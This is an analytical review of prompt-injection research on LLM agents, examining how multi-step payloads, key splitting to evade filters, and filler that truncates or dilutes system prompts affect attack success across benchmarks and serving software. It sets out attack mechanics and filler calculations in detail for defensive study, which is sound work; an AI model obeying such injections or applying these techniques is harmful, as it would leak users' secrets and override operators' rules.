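| Title | 100% | 100% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| Link text | 100% | 100% | 83.3% | 70.0% |

On average, the rate falls from 99.2% for payloads that require one request to 77.1% for those that require four. It falls in all eight comparisons, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

A run counts here as soon as one request arrives, even if the agent then stops, so pᵏ does not explain the drop of 22 points. If q and p were constant, the rate would be q × p for both payloads. The more complex payload, with its larger k, therefore made the agent less likely to start (a lower q) or less likely to get the first request out (a lower p for the first step).

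Lan and colleagues offer two explanations: the longer instruction competes with the rest of the page for the model's attention, and the model has to keep track of the pieces over several tool calls. Losing track mainly explains failures after the first request, so it accounts for little of this drop. Truncation may also have contributed, because the software cut each field of the page to 500 characters and a payload that ran past the limit would have lost its end.

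Lan and colleagues define a completion rate, the share of runs in which all four pieces arrive, but don't report its value. It can't be higher than 77.1%. If each of the other three requests succeeded 90% of the time, completion would be about 56%, and at 70% it would be about 26%. The published results are compatible with both figures, though they represent very different levels of risk.

The figures for what the requests contained are also inconclusive. Leak@1 is the share of runs in which the first request contains sensitive data, and Leak@3 is the share in which any of the first three does, so Leak@3 can't be lower than Leak@1. But for the four-part payloads, Leak@1 is 26.3% and Leak@3 is 15.8%, so at least one of these figures doesn't match its definition. If Leak@1 is right, about two thirds of the runs that contacted the server sent nothing sensitive in the first request. The agent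 may have filled in the wrong data, or the detector may have missed fragments of only four characters. In the worked example of the attack, four such fragments cover 16 of the key's 20 characters, so an agent that made all four requests would still not have sent the whole key.

Yu and colleagues report a similar drop on Qwen-2.5-7B, where direct attacks succeeded 85.1% of the time and "multi-hop" attacks 55.4%. They don't define "multi-hop", but they list it among ways to disguise an attack, along with base64 (a text encoding), which succeeded 45.2% of the time, and leetspeak (letters swapped for digits), which succeeded 62.1% of the time. It may therefore mean an instruction that the model has to piece together by following references, rather than one that needs several actions. A disguised instruction only works on a model that can decode it, so a weak model can also escape an attack by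 failing to decode it.

Both comparisons come from the 7B version of Qwen 2.5. They suggest that more complex injected instructions are less likely to succeed against a model of this size, but can't show whether the effect is smaller for a larger one.

### Do weak agents try and fail?

AgentDojo compared more models. Debenedetti and colleagues built simulated workplaces with email, Slack, banking and travel booking, and paired 97 user tasks with injected goals to make 629 test cases. The injected goals take between one and twenty steps. A program checks the final state of the workplace, for example whether the money has moved, so an attack that stops partway counts as a failure.

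The models date from 2024 and are long obsolete, but their results are the usual source for the claim that more capable agents are easier to attack. In the table, a user's task counts as completed under attack only if the agent also avoids harmful side effects.

| Model | User tasks completed, no attack | User tasks completed under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |
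| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.1% | 34.2% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.6% | 28.9% | 25.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 53.1% | 33.2% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4% | 54.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |

The ASR tends to rise with benign utility, the share of user tasks completed without an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues call this a form of inverse scaling and consider it unsurprising, because weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when they try to follow the injected instructions. They thus attribute the trend to p rather than q.

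The explanation is plausible, but AgentDojo doesn't measure adoption separately, and the middle column gives some reason to doubt it. Command R+, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash completed about as many user tasks under attack as without one. If they had often started the attacker's task and failed, they would probably have completed fewer. For Llama 3 70B, which was about as capable as GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number fell by almost half. The injection did tell agents to return to the user's task afterwards, so an agent that failed at the attacker's task could still have completed the user's. Still, some of the weak models may have ignored the injection, in which case their q was also low.

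Claude 3 Opus departs from the trend in the other direction. It completed two thirds of the user tasks but had a lower ASR than Gemini 1.5 Flash. A model that competent could presumably have achieved many of the attacker's goals, so its low ASR is much more likely to reflect resistance than inability.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *When the Manual Lies*, a more recent benchmark. They studied tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to outside software. The attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads before using the tool. The benchmark has 32 attacks in six categories. Liu and colleagues ran each attack five times against eight models, then inspected the files and logs to see whether the harm had occurred.

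GPT-4o carried out the hidden instructions 99.7% of the time and Qwen3 32B 72.3%, the lowest rate of the eight models. Liu and colleagues call this a "Paradox of Capability", in which a model that attends to every detail of a description also attends to the malicious ones. They write that less capable models such as Qwen3 32B sometimes "failed safely" because they could not follow the multi-step attack. They give the example of unauthorised system commands, where attacks on Qwen3 32B succeeded only 15% of the time.

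The rest of their results fit this explanation poorly. Qwen3 32B had an ASR of 96% for code injection, 98% for leaking sensitive information and 96% for misusing files. Both Claude models and both DeepSeek models were at about 65% for misusing files, so the supposedly less capable model was much more vulnerable there. It also completed 98% of the users' own requests, more than any model except GPT-4o. Those requests may have been easier than the attacks, but it still seems odd to attribute such a reliable model's low ASR to inability. Its 15% could equally reflect training that made it less likely to follow system commands. Liu and colleagues would need to count how often it started on the commands to tell which explanation is right, but they assert the inability without measuring it.

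They also describe runs in which DeepSeek and Claude models carried out an attack, detected that the result conflicted with the user's goal and tried to undo it. A capable model may be able to restore a file it deleted, but it can't take back a key it has already sent. The formula has no term for such recovery.

### Hijacked agents and finished attacks

WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, measures adoption and completion separately. According to *Meta-SecAlign*, its intermediate ASR counts runs in which the injection diverts the agent at any point, and its end-to-end ASR counts those in which the agent completes the attacker's task. In the formula, the intermediate rate is close to q and the end-to-end rate is q × pᵏ, so dividing the end-to-end rate by the intermediate rate gives the share of diverted runs in which the agent completes the attacker's task.

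Reports of WASP's results often omit this distinction. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) gives an ASR of 16% to 86% for mainstream web agents without specifying whether this is the intermediate or the end-to-end rate. It is probably the intermediate rate, because *ceLLMate* (2025), a project to confine browser agents, describes WASP's end-to-end rates as low. A reader who took 86% as the share of completed attacks would greatly overestimate the attackers' success.

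A third possible cause of a low rate on WASP is that the agent never read the injection. In one task, the user asks the agent to post a fixed comment on a software issue, which it can do without reading the description that contains the injection. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which the right comment depends on what the description says. In that version, an agent that ignores the injection must still process the text around it.

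Other benchmarks use definitions that make their results hard to apply to multi-step payloads:

- For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan attacked a new model in 85 realistic situations, but chose goals that the agent could reach in a single turn. This mostly measures q.
- *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), based on a public competition with about 271,000 attempts, counted an attack only if the agent also hid it from the user, which in effect adds a step.
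- *INFUSE* (2026) gives an average ASR of 19.6% when a language model judges the runs and 15.4% when a fixed check does.

One comparison in *INFUSE* is also consistent with premise 2 but doesn't establish it. By the language model's judgement, attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. These rates don't show whether GPT-5-Nano refused, misunderstood or made a mistake halfway. They also don't consistently rise with capability, since GPT-5.4, a later model than GPT-5, was compromised in 12.6% of runs.

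### More reasoning in the same model

Researchers can also vary competence by changing how much the same model reasons before it acts. Sun and Zhang (2026) did this in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, using OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to control a simulated robot arm. The overall attack success rate (ASR) was 72% at low reasoning effort, 75% at medium and 94% at high. They conclude that a more capable agent is more likely to complete a harmful task.

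These figures combine three kinds of harm, and only one of them is prompt injection. The others are harmful requests from the user and requests that seem harmless but are dangerous, such as wiping electronics with a wet cloth. The published percentages imply the following counts.

| Reasoning effort | Dangerous but innocent requests | Malicious users | Injections | All episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
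| Low | 12 of 17 | 4 of 8 | 10 of 11 | 26 of 36 |
| Medium | 13 of 17 | 5 of 8 | 9 of 11 | 27 of 36 |
| High | 16 of 17 | 7 of 7 | 10 of 11 | 33 of 35 |

The whole increase comes from the other two kinds. The injections succeeded about equally often at every level, but 11 episodes are too few to detect a modest difference. For 10 successes out of 11, the 95% interval is about 62% to 98%.

The experiment does illustrate the role of p, though. Annotators labelled each episode as a success, a refusal or a failed attempt, and they found no refusals, so every miss was a failed attempt. With adoption at or near 100%, only reliability could change, and it had more room to improve on some tasks than others. Drawing a prohibited image takes a long series of accurate strokes, while one injection only required the agent to change a number in a configuration file. Sun and Zhang counted that injection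 as a success as soon as the file had changed.

Reasoning effort also differs from model size, because changing it doesn't change the weights. Extra reasoning could affect q as well as p, and other tests have found that it makes some models more resistant to injection.

### A failed attack is not resistance

When a weak model tries to follow an injection but fails to complete it, its low ASR is little evidence that it is secure, because the attacker only needs to ask for something easier. In the invented example, the small model has an ASR of 10% against an eight-step payload and 48% against a one-step payload. If a single request would serve the attacker just as well, 48% is the relevant number, and the small model is more vulnerable than the large one.

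The Silent Egress results fit this reply. With the same model and secret, the simpler payload got a request out in 99% of runs, compared with 77% for the payload that split the key. The attacker split the key only to get past filters that look for a whole key in a single request.

A better payload can turn failures into successes even when the goal stays the same. *MUZZLE* (2026), a system that searches automatically for attacks on web agents, achieved its goals end to end in 86.7% of runs, while WASP's fixed templates succeeded in 20% on the same goals. The comparison favours *MUZZLE*, because its developers chose goals for which they had already confirmed a working attack. But it shows that most of the templates' failures were not due to the agents' resistance. In AgentDojo, an injection disguised as an important message from the user succeeded against GPT-4o more than ten times as often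 as a bare to-do note with the same goals.

Attackers can't reduce every goal to one step. For example, an agent has to find a key before it can send it. An operator can also force an attacker to use more steps, for instance by blocking any request that contains a complete key. A model that often fails at multi-step tasks does leak less when an injection requires several steps.

However, that protection mostly disappears when the model completes each step more reliably. Suppose the operator replaces the small model with one that is just as likely to start following the injected instructions but completes each step correctly 98% of the time instead of 80%. The ASR rises from 48% to 59% for a one-step payload, and from 10% to 51% for an eight-step payload.

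## Padding that pushes earlier instructions out of the context window

An injected instruction often conflicts with a rule in the system prompt, such as a rule against sending user data to outside addresses. In a displacement attack, the attacker removes that rule by supplying so much text that the input no longer fits in the context window. The software around the model then discards the oldest part of the input, which usually includes the system prompt. Premise 4 is that the attacker needs more text to do this when the context window is larger.

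### How much filler it takes

In the running example, the input consists of the system prompt, the user's request and the web page, in that order. The attacker puts the filler at the top of the page and the payload at the bottom. Let C be the context window, S the system prompt, U the user's request, P the filler and M the payload, all measured in tokens. The window also has to hold the model's answer, so the software reserves R tokens for it. The input fits as long as

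S + U + P + M ≤ C − R

Suppose the software deals with a longer input by deleting tokens from the front until the rest fits. The system prompt goes first, and it is completely gone once the text after it fills the available space:

U + P + M ≥ C − R, or P ≥ C − R − U − M

The amount of filler needed to remove the whole system prompt doesn't depend on S, so the attacker doesn't need to know how long the prompt is. With a window of 4,096 tokens, a reserve of 512, a request of 100 and a payload of 150, the attacker needs 3,334 tokens of filler. S affects only when the system prompt starts to be cut. A prompt of 300 tokens would begin to lose its opening words at 3,035 tokens of filler. Past 3,334, the software starts deleting the user's request, which is gone at 3,434, but it keeps the payload because the payload comes last.

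Deleting the start of the input can also make the attack fail. FAUN.dev's *Local AI Engineering with Ollama*, a course on running models locally, gives an example in which about 110 tokens of tool descriptions follow a system prompt of about 40 tokens. If the software deletes both, the model may no longer have the information needed to choose the tool that would send the user's key, or to call it.

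### Who pays for the filler

Companies that host models usually charge per input token. The table uses an assumed price of $3 per million tokens and about four characters per token, with R, U and M as above.

| Context window | Filler needed | Size of the filler | Cost each time a model reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 3,334 | 13 KB | $0.01 |
| 32,768 | 32,006 | 128 KB | $0.10 |
| 262,144 | 261,382 | 1.0 MB | $0.78 |
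| 1,000,000 | 999,238 | 4.0 MB | $3.00 |

Filling a million-token window takes about 250 times as much text as filling a 4,096-token one. In an indirect injection, however, the victim usually pays for those tokens, because whoever runs the assistant is billed for them. The attacker only has to write the page containing the filler once and host a file about the size of a photograph. If a thousand assistants read the page, their operators pay $3,000 in total. If an agent calls the model five more times with the page still in its context, its operator pays for the filler each time, though some providers discount repeated text. The attacker pays for tokens only when using their own account, for example to test the attack.

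An attacker's main difficulty with a large window is getting enough text into it. A tool that fetches web pages may refuse a 4 MB page or pass on only the beginning, which would cut off a payload at the end. The Silent Egress experiment limited each field to 500 characters. Four fields come to about 500 tokens, so a single page could not have pushed anything out of even a 4,096-token window. This limit would protect small and large models equally.

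### What the software does with input that is too long

The formula assumes that the software deletes the oldest tokens regardless of what they contain. Some software does this. In LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, one of the model connections has a documented setting that removes tokens from the start of any prompt longer than a set length (2,048 tokens by default).

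Other software protects the system prompt. The chat framework kani always includes it, then adds as many messages as will fit, starting with the latest, according to its documentation page *Build the Chat Prompt*. Developers at EURECOM, a French research institute, planned a similar approach after their chatbot began to misbehave in long conversations, probably because it had exceeded its 32K window. Their plan gives priority to the system prompt, then the user's last message, shortened if necessary, and finally the chat history. With either approach, adding filler pushes out more of the conversation but not the system prompt.

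Ollama is designed to keep the system prompt in the window, but it doesn't always do so. An older version of its source code starts from the latest message and adds earlier ones until the window is full. According to a comment in the code, the latest message and all system messages are kept. In the running example, the latest message is the page that the tool returned. If that page nearly fills the window, the code drops the user's request but keeps the system prompt, which is the instruction the attacker wanted to remove.

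If the page alone is longer than the window, the prompt can't fit with its messages whole, so a later step cuts individual tokens. *Ollama truncating input prompt context size*, a bug report from October 2025, describes such a cut happening without an attacker. The user had set a document-search program to 8,192 tokens, but Ollama was still running the model with 4,096. According to its log, Ollama cut a prompt of 4,339 tokens to 4,096, protecting only the first four. The user said the model then made things up because the cut had removed its instructions.

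The older code also appears to have a bug. When the input is one system message and one over-long user message, it drops the system message entirely, despite the comment. It collects system messages only from before the message being added, which in this case is the system message itself. An application that pastes a web page into the user's message would lose its rules as soon as the two messages together exceeded the window. The code compares the prompt with the whole window and reserves nothing for the answer, so with the 300-token system prompt from the earlier example, the rules would disappear when the filler passed 3,546 tokens.

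The operator may not notice when Ollama drops old messages, because it returns no error and records the event only in a detailed log that is off by default, according to FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*.

Rejecting an oversized input is safer than truncating it. The server in llama.cpp normally returns an error when a request exceeds its window, so filler can stop the assistant from answering but can't remove its rules. These errors are inconvenient in a long chat, so a contributor's proposal, *server : add chat truncation to keep chat going* (ltoniazzi, 2026), would have the server shorten the conversation instead. This would be less secure unless the new code protected the system prompt. The llama.cpp programs also have an option for how many tokens of the initial prompt to keep, which Debian's manual page lists as zero by default.

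Cohere, which sells access to its models over the internet, has an automatic setting that shortens inputs that are too long. According to Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?*, the setting splits documents into chunks, ranks them by relevance and drops the least relevant until the input fits. It never drops the last few messages, and returns an error if they don't fit. This setting would drop random filler first. An attacker would need filler that looked relevant to the user's question, and even that would mainly displace other documents.

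Long windows don't remove the need for such rules. On Google's developer forum, users of the company's Antigravity coding tool describe a notice that the server had cleared the beginning of a conversation because it had grown too large. In *The server cleared a prefix of the conversation*, one of them says the tool then mixed up several conversations. Other agents replace old messages with a summary. A rule then survives only if the summary includes it, and the attacker's text may influence the summary.

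### Crowding out evidence

In a system that searches a collection of documents before answering, filler can displace evidence even if the system prompt is safe. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes how the software selects, orders and shortens documents to fit a fixed space. An attacker who gets long documents into the collection can fill that space and leave no room for accurate ones.

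Suppose the budget is 3,000 tokens and each legitimate document has 500. The software goes down the search results and adds every document that still fits. If the attacker's document ranks first and is 2,600 tokens long, only 400 tokens remain, so no legitimate document fits. The attacker has displaced up to six legitimate documents with less text than it took to push the system prompt out of the 4,096-token window.

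This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the model's context window. If an operator moves to a model with a million-token window but keeps the budget at 3,000 tokens, perhaps to save money, the attacker needs as much padding as before. Palanisamy and colleagues note that the attack is hard to detect because each document may look harmless on its own. Among other measures, they recommend limiting how much of the budget one source can use. They review this kind of attack but don't measure how often it succeeds.

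### Can displacement start at 60% of the window?

*In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (Cohen, 2025) tests padding against a browser agent. A program generates malicious web pages, records whether the agent clicks a forbidden link, and uses the result to write the next page. For "context stuffing" attacks, the program varied the amount of filler. These attacks became effective when the page took up more than 60–70% of the agent's context window, which Cohen attributes to the page gradually displacing the system prompt.

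Truncation can begin when the page fills only 65% of the window, because the page is only part of the input. In the 4,096-token example, the reserve and the request take up 612 tokens, which leaves 3,484, or 85% of the window, for the system prompt and the page. If the system prompt has 1,026 tokens, truncation begins when the page reaches 60% of the window. If it has 617, truncation begins at 70%. An agent with several tool descriptions could easily have a system prompt of this length.

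This explanation is much less plausible for a large window. In a 128,000-token window, a threshold of 60–70% would require a system prompt of about 38,000 to 51,000 tokens, which seems implausibly long for the simple test agent Cohen built. The software might have enforced a lower limit than the model's window, or the filler might have weakened the system prompt without removing it. Cohen's definition of stuffing includes both displacement and this kind of dilution.

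Cohen does not give the size of the agent's context window, the number of trials or the success rate at each length, so we can't tell from the result which of these explanations is right. The result is also weak evidence because Cohen presents several of the study's other results as illustrations or projections. Recording the exact text that reached the model would settle the question, because displacement can't be the cause if the system prompt was still complete at 65%.

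Cohen also suggests reserving the first 20% and last 10% of the window for the system prompt. The page could then take up at most 70%, so no amount of filler could displace the rules.

### Rules in the weights stay put

Truncation deletes text from the input but does not change the model's weights. A model trained to refuse certain requests can therefore still refuse them without a system prompt.

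Liao (2025), in *Overcoming State Inertia*, ran a small padding test on Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. Liao had modified the model to give less weight to older turns of a conversation, so that it would follow a user's latest preference. This could also weaken safety rules at the start, so Liao added a shield that exempts the system prompt. In the test, Liao gave the model more than 3,200 tokens of false updates, such as claims that the rules no longer applied, followed by three requests. The first concerned explosives, the second concerned biological weapons, and the third tried to suppress refusals. The model refused the first and third and answered the second with safety information, whether the shield was on or off.

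Liao concludes that modern models hold safety constraints in their weights as well as in the prompt. This is plausible, but the test probably never removed the prompt from the context window. The base model accepts 128K tokens, and 3,200 is 2.5% of that. Liao also doesn't report that the software cut any text.

Switching off the shield may not have weakened the prompt much either. The modification multiplies the attention a model gives to earlier text by e^(−0.5 × d / 8), before rescaling, where d is the distance in turns. The factor is 0.94 if the flood arrived as one turn and 0.08 if it was spread over 40, but Liao doesn't give the number of turns. Three requests are also too few to establish a rate, because a flood that worked 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row in about 5% of tests.

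Even if padding can't displace general refusals, many of the rules that matter to an operator are not in the weights. For example, a rule that a particular company's assistant may send messages only to addresses inside the company exists only in the system prompt, unless the operator also enforces it in the software that runs the tools. Defensive training like that of *Meta-SecAlign* changes the weights, so padding can't remove what the model has learned about ignoring commands in data.

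### Memory and the window a model actually gets

Premise 4 is usually applied to model size on the assumption that a larger model runs with a larger window. In practice the operator chooses the window, and memory limits the choice. While a model reads, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token in every layer. This key–value cache saves it from recomputing them for each new token. The memory needed per token is

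2 × layers × key–value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

where a key–value head is one of the parallel sets of keys and values in a layer. Alibaba's published configuration for Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, 4 key–value heads and 128 numbers per head. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number, this comes to 57,344 bytes per token. The other models in the table also have 128 numbers per head.

| Model | Layers | Key–value heads | Cache per token | Cache for 4,096 tokens | Cache for 128K tokens |
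|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4 | 57 KB | 0.23 GB | 7.5 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 8 | 131 KB | 0.54 GB | 17.2 GB |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 8 | 262 KB | 1.07 GB | 34.4 GB |

On the same machine, the larger model has less room for a long input because its weights and cache both take up more memory. On a 24 GB graphics card, Qwen2.5-32B at about 4.9 bits per weight needs 20 GB for its weights. The remaining 4 GB holds a cache of about 15,000 tokens. The 7B model at the same precision leaves 19 GB, more than enough for its full 128K window. These figures ignore some working memory, but the difference between the models is too large for that to matter.

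Quantisation can also lengthen the context window. On a 16 GB card, the 7B model at 16 bits leaves room for about 13,000 tokens of input, while its 4-bit version leaves room for all 128K. Quantising the cache saves more memory. According to Ollama's *FAQ*, storing the cache at 8 bits halves its size and usually has no noticeable effect on quality, while 4 bits cuts it to a quarter but may noticeably reduce quality in longer contexts.

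Small local models nevertheless often run with short windows, because many people leave the default in place. Ollama's default is 4,096 tokens on most home graphics cards. An 8 GB card running the 4-bit Qwen model has room for about 57,000 tokens, 14 times the default. But the default also has to suit models that need more memory per token and users who run several requests at once. According to Stanford's guide to one of its computing clusters, some coding agents need 64K tokens or more.

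Serving software can affect the length of the context window more than the model does. Docker's *Configuration options* lists a default of 4,096 tokens for models that its Model Runner serves through llama.cpp, although the figure varies by model. With vLLM, another serving program, the default is the longest window the model was trained for. Large models can also be served with short windows. In *google/gemma-3-27b-it running into token limit*, auerovkh reports that a hosted 27-billion-parameter model returned an error after three or four messages because the input had reached 4,182 tokens, exceeding the 4,096-token limit.

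With a window that short, an attacker would need about 3,300 tokens of filler to displace earlier instructions if the software deleted the oldest text, but could not displace anything if the software rejected the input, as that service did. The attacker would need about 300 times as much filler against the version of Qwen2.5 7B with a million-token window, provided the operator had about 57 GB of memory for the cache. How hard it is to displace instructions therefore depends on the length of the window the operator serves and on what the software does when the window is full. Parameter count matters mainly because larger models use more memory, which tends to make the window shorter.

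## Padding that weakens instructions still inside the window

Software that always keeps the system prompt stops filler from displacing the operator's rules, but filler can still weaken them by dilution. In the running example, the model would read the rule against sending user data to outside addresses, then thousands of tokens of filler, and then the payload. It might follow the payload even if it would have obeyed the rule on a short page.

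### How a rule loses influence

Language models use a mechanism called attention, which sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. A model has many attention heads working in parallel. Each head gives every earlier token i a score sᵢ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

Extra tokens therefore reduce the attention weight on the tokens already there. In an invented example, a rule has 20 tokens that each score 5. The table gives the rule's share of one head's attention when each filler token scores 0, and when each scores 2 because the filler covers a related topic.

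| Filler tokens | Rule's share, unrelated filler | Rule's share, related filler |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 23% | 4% |
| 100,000 | 3% | 0.4% |

A real model combines many attention heads across dozens of layers, and training can make some of them score rules highly regardless of what else is in the input. A small share of one head's attention therefore doesn't necessarily mean the rule has little influence.

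Filler also reduces the weight given to the payload, but a payload at the bottom of the page sits right next to the model's response, while the rule is thousands of tokens away. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models handle such distances less well because these distances are uncommon in training. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety training may have a similar gap, because its examples usually put the refusal immediately after the harmful request. Neither group tested its explanation by changing how a model was trained.

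Position can also matter apart from distance. In "Lost in the Middle" (2024), Nelson Liu and colleagues found that earlier models used information at the start and end of a long input better than information in between. On that account, a system prompt at the very start would be fairly well placed, unlike a rule that the user states halfway through a long conversation.

### Advertised and usable windows

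A model's performance can fall well before its input fills the advertised context window. Hadeliya and colleagues measured this with AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, such as fraud and disinformation, with harmless counterparts. They used the easiest version of the tasks, which includes step-by-step instructions, so that failures would mostly be due to padding rather than poor planning. They then added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of one of four types of padding:

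- random tokens;
- fiction unrelated to the task;
- encyclopaedia and textbook passages on a related topic;
- descriptions of other tasks, which the agent was told to ignore.

The table shows what happened when random padding followed the task.

| Model | Advertised window | Score on harmless tasks | Refusal of harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1M | 80% → 40% at 200K | about 5% → 40% at 200K |
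| Grok 4 Fast | 2M | sharp drop between 50K and 100K, zero at 200K | about 80% → 10% at 200K |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128K | about 10 points lower at the longest padding | slight dip, then a rise near the limit |
| GPT-5 | 400K | stable up to 10K, not tested further | very high throughout |

Hadeliya and colleagues summarise the first two rows as losses of more than 50% by 100,000 tokens in models with windows of one to two million. Their detailed results fit this well for Grok, which broke down at 5% or less of its advertised window. For GPT-4.1-nano, however, they report that performance on harmless tasks halved at 200,000 tokens, not 100,000. GPT-5 could not handle 200,000 tokens of padding, half its advertised window. DeepSeek-V3.1 held up best on harmless tasks among the three models tested with long padding, despite having the shortest window of all four. A large advertised window did not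 guarantee reliable performance in these models, though all four date from 2025 and newer ones may use long inputs better.

The refusal rates moved in opposite directions, and neither change is easy to interpret as a change in safety. Grok refused less often, but by 200,000 tokens it could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so it wasn't carrying out the harmful ones instead. The size of its fall in refusals is also uncertain, because the abstract gives a final rate of about 10%, while the results section gives half the original 80%. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often as its performance on harmless tasks halved. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of these refusals, so they may reflect a breakdown in the model's performance. At 800,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano refused less often than at 200,000, while its ability kept declining.

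In a small share of cases, the agent used a tool before it refused, and for Grok in particular this share grew with the length of the padding. In the running example, an agent that refuses after sending the first piece of the key has already leaked part of it.

These tests used harmful requests from the user, not injections, so they don't show whether padding makes a model more likely to obey instructions in a web page. They do show that padding can make a model apply the rules in its weights less consistently, which limits the protection those rules provide.

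Two of the comparisons are more directly relevant to injection. For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok, performance on harmful tasks declined more slowly when the padding came before the task. In the running example, the user's request comes before the filler and the payload comes after it, so the filler should interfere more with the user's task than with the attacker's. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest when the padding was unrelated fiction, followed by related text, then random tokens, and lowest when it was descriptions of other tasks. These descriptions most resemble an injection because they contain commands the agent shouldn't follow. However, Hadeliya and colleagues don't report whether the agent carried out any of those commands or merely lost track of its own task.

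### Harmful requests beside harmless text

Shah and colleagues tested whether long, harmless text makes a model more likely to comply with a harmful request. They took 80 requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, and followed each with generated passages that covered a related topic but did not contain the answer. They counted an attack as successful only if a classifier judged that the response fulfilled the request.

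| Model | ASR, request alone | ASR with long text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 58% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 28.8% |

Llama's increase is large, from 19 of the 80 requests to 47. Gemini's is only about five requests and could easily be chance. Mistral refused less often as the text grew longer, but its answers also became less useful to an attacker, so its ASR fell slightly. Long text can therefore weaken both a model's refusals and its ability to do what the attacker wants.

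On Llama, padding on the same topic as the request had a much larger effect than unrelated web code. Shah and colleagues think related text draws attention away from the harmful request, while unrelated text receives little. Their explanation matches the simple attention calculation above, in which related filler takes a larger share, but they did not measure attention directly.

In a separate test with 20,000 tokens of text, the attack worked best when the request came first. On Llama, the ASR fell steadily as the request moved towards the end. On Qwen, the ASR was lowest when the request was around the middle, even though the model refused least often there. Qwen had apparently overlooked the request, which is known as the "lost in the middle" effect.

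Attackers may not need anything close to a full window. Shah and colleagues asked how an attacker should divide a fixed budget of B tokens between longer text and more attempts. With L tokens of text and about 100 tokens for the request, the attacker can make N = B / (100 + L) attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With a budget of 10,000 tokens, the best length was about 1,000, which allows nine attempts instead of the 100 possible without filler. With 50,000 tokens, it was about 10,000, which allows five attempts instead of 500. Even the longer text takes up only about 8% of a 128K window.

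Differences in task and text length may explain why these results differ from those of Hadeliya and colleagues, whose agents became worse at a task when padding followed it. Shah and colleagues mostly asked for a single written answer and used much shorter text, so the models could often still answer after they had stopped refusing. The agents in the other study had to make several correct tool calls after as many as 200,000 tokens. More filler may therefore help an attacker only until the model can no longer complete the payload. It would probably take less filler to make the model fail on a payload with many steps, since Hadeliya and colleagues found that performance tended to deteriorate faster on tasks requiring multi-step reasoning.

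### The same injection in short and long text

*LC-Inj-SQuAD* comes closest to isolating the effect of length on prompt injection. In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) built this benchmark from short passages that each contain the answer to a question. They kept the sentence with the answer and used a language model to expand the text on either side of it, checking that the sentence alone was enough to answer the question. This gave 694 pairs, each with a short and a long text that share a question and answer. The long versions average 4,927 tokens, while earlier benchmarks of this kind mostly used passages of 100 to 300 words.

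Phan and colleagues added five kinds of injection to both versions and tested three models. They also tried simple defences that add text to the prompt. Each cell gives the average ASR on the short texts, then on the long ones.

| Defence | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% → 87.4% | 70.5% → 75.5% | 76.5% → 73.5% |
| Reminder not to follow instructions in the data | 89.8% → 85.5% | 43.1% → 81.4% | 70.5% → 71.4% |
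| Warning about malicious content | 85.9% → 87.5% | 51.1% → 80.4% | 64.7% → 59.2% |
| User's request repeated after the data | 61.6% → 52.2% | 29.4% → 25.5% | 32.6% → 27.7% |

Text length has little effect on the ASR without a defence, but on the 70B model it greatly weakens the reminder. On short texts, the reminder lowers the ASR from 70.5% to 43.1%. On long texts, the model does slightly worse with the reminder than without it. For an injection that imitates a finished exchange between user and assistant, the ASR with the reminder rises from 22.8% on short texts to 89.2% on long ones.

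This is a clear case of dilution, because the padding was only about 5,000 tokens, and pushing the reminder out of a 128K window would take roughly 130,000, or 26 times as much text. The large window therefore gave the reminder very little protection.

The other two models don't show the same effect, partly because the reminder hardly worked on them even with short texts, and padding can only weaken a rule that the model was following. But the warning lowered Qwen's ASR by 12 points on short texts and by slightly more on long ones. Only the largest of the three models, by parameter count, shows a strong loss. Dilution might affect larger models more because they follow the operator's rules better in the first place, but three models are too few to establish that, especially since the two Llama models come from different releases.

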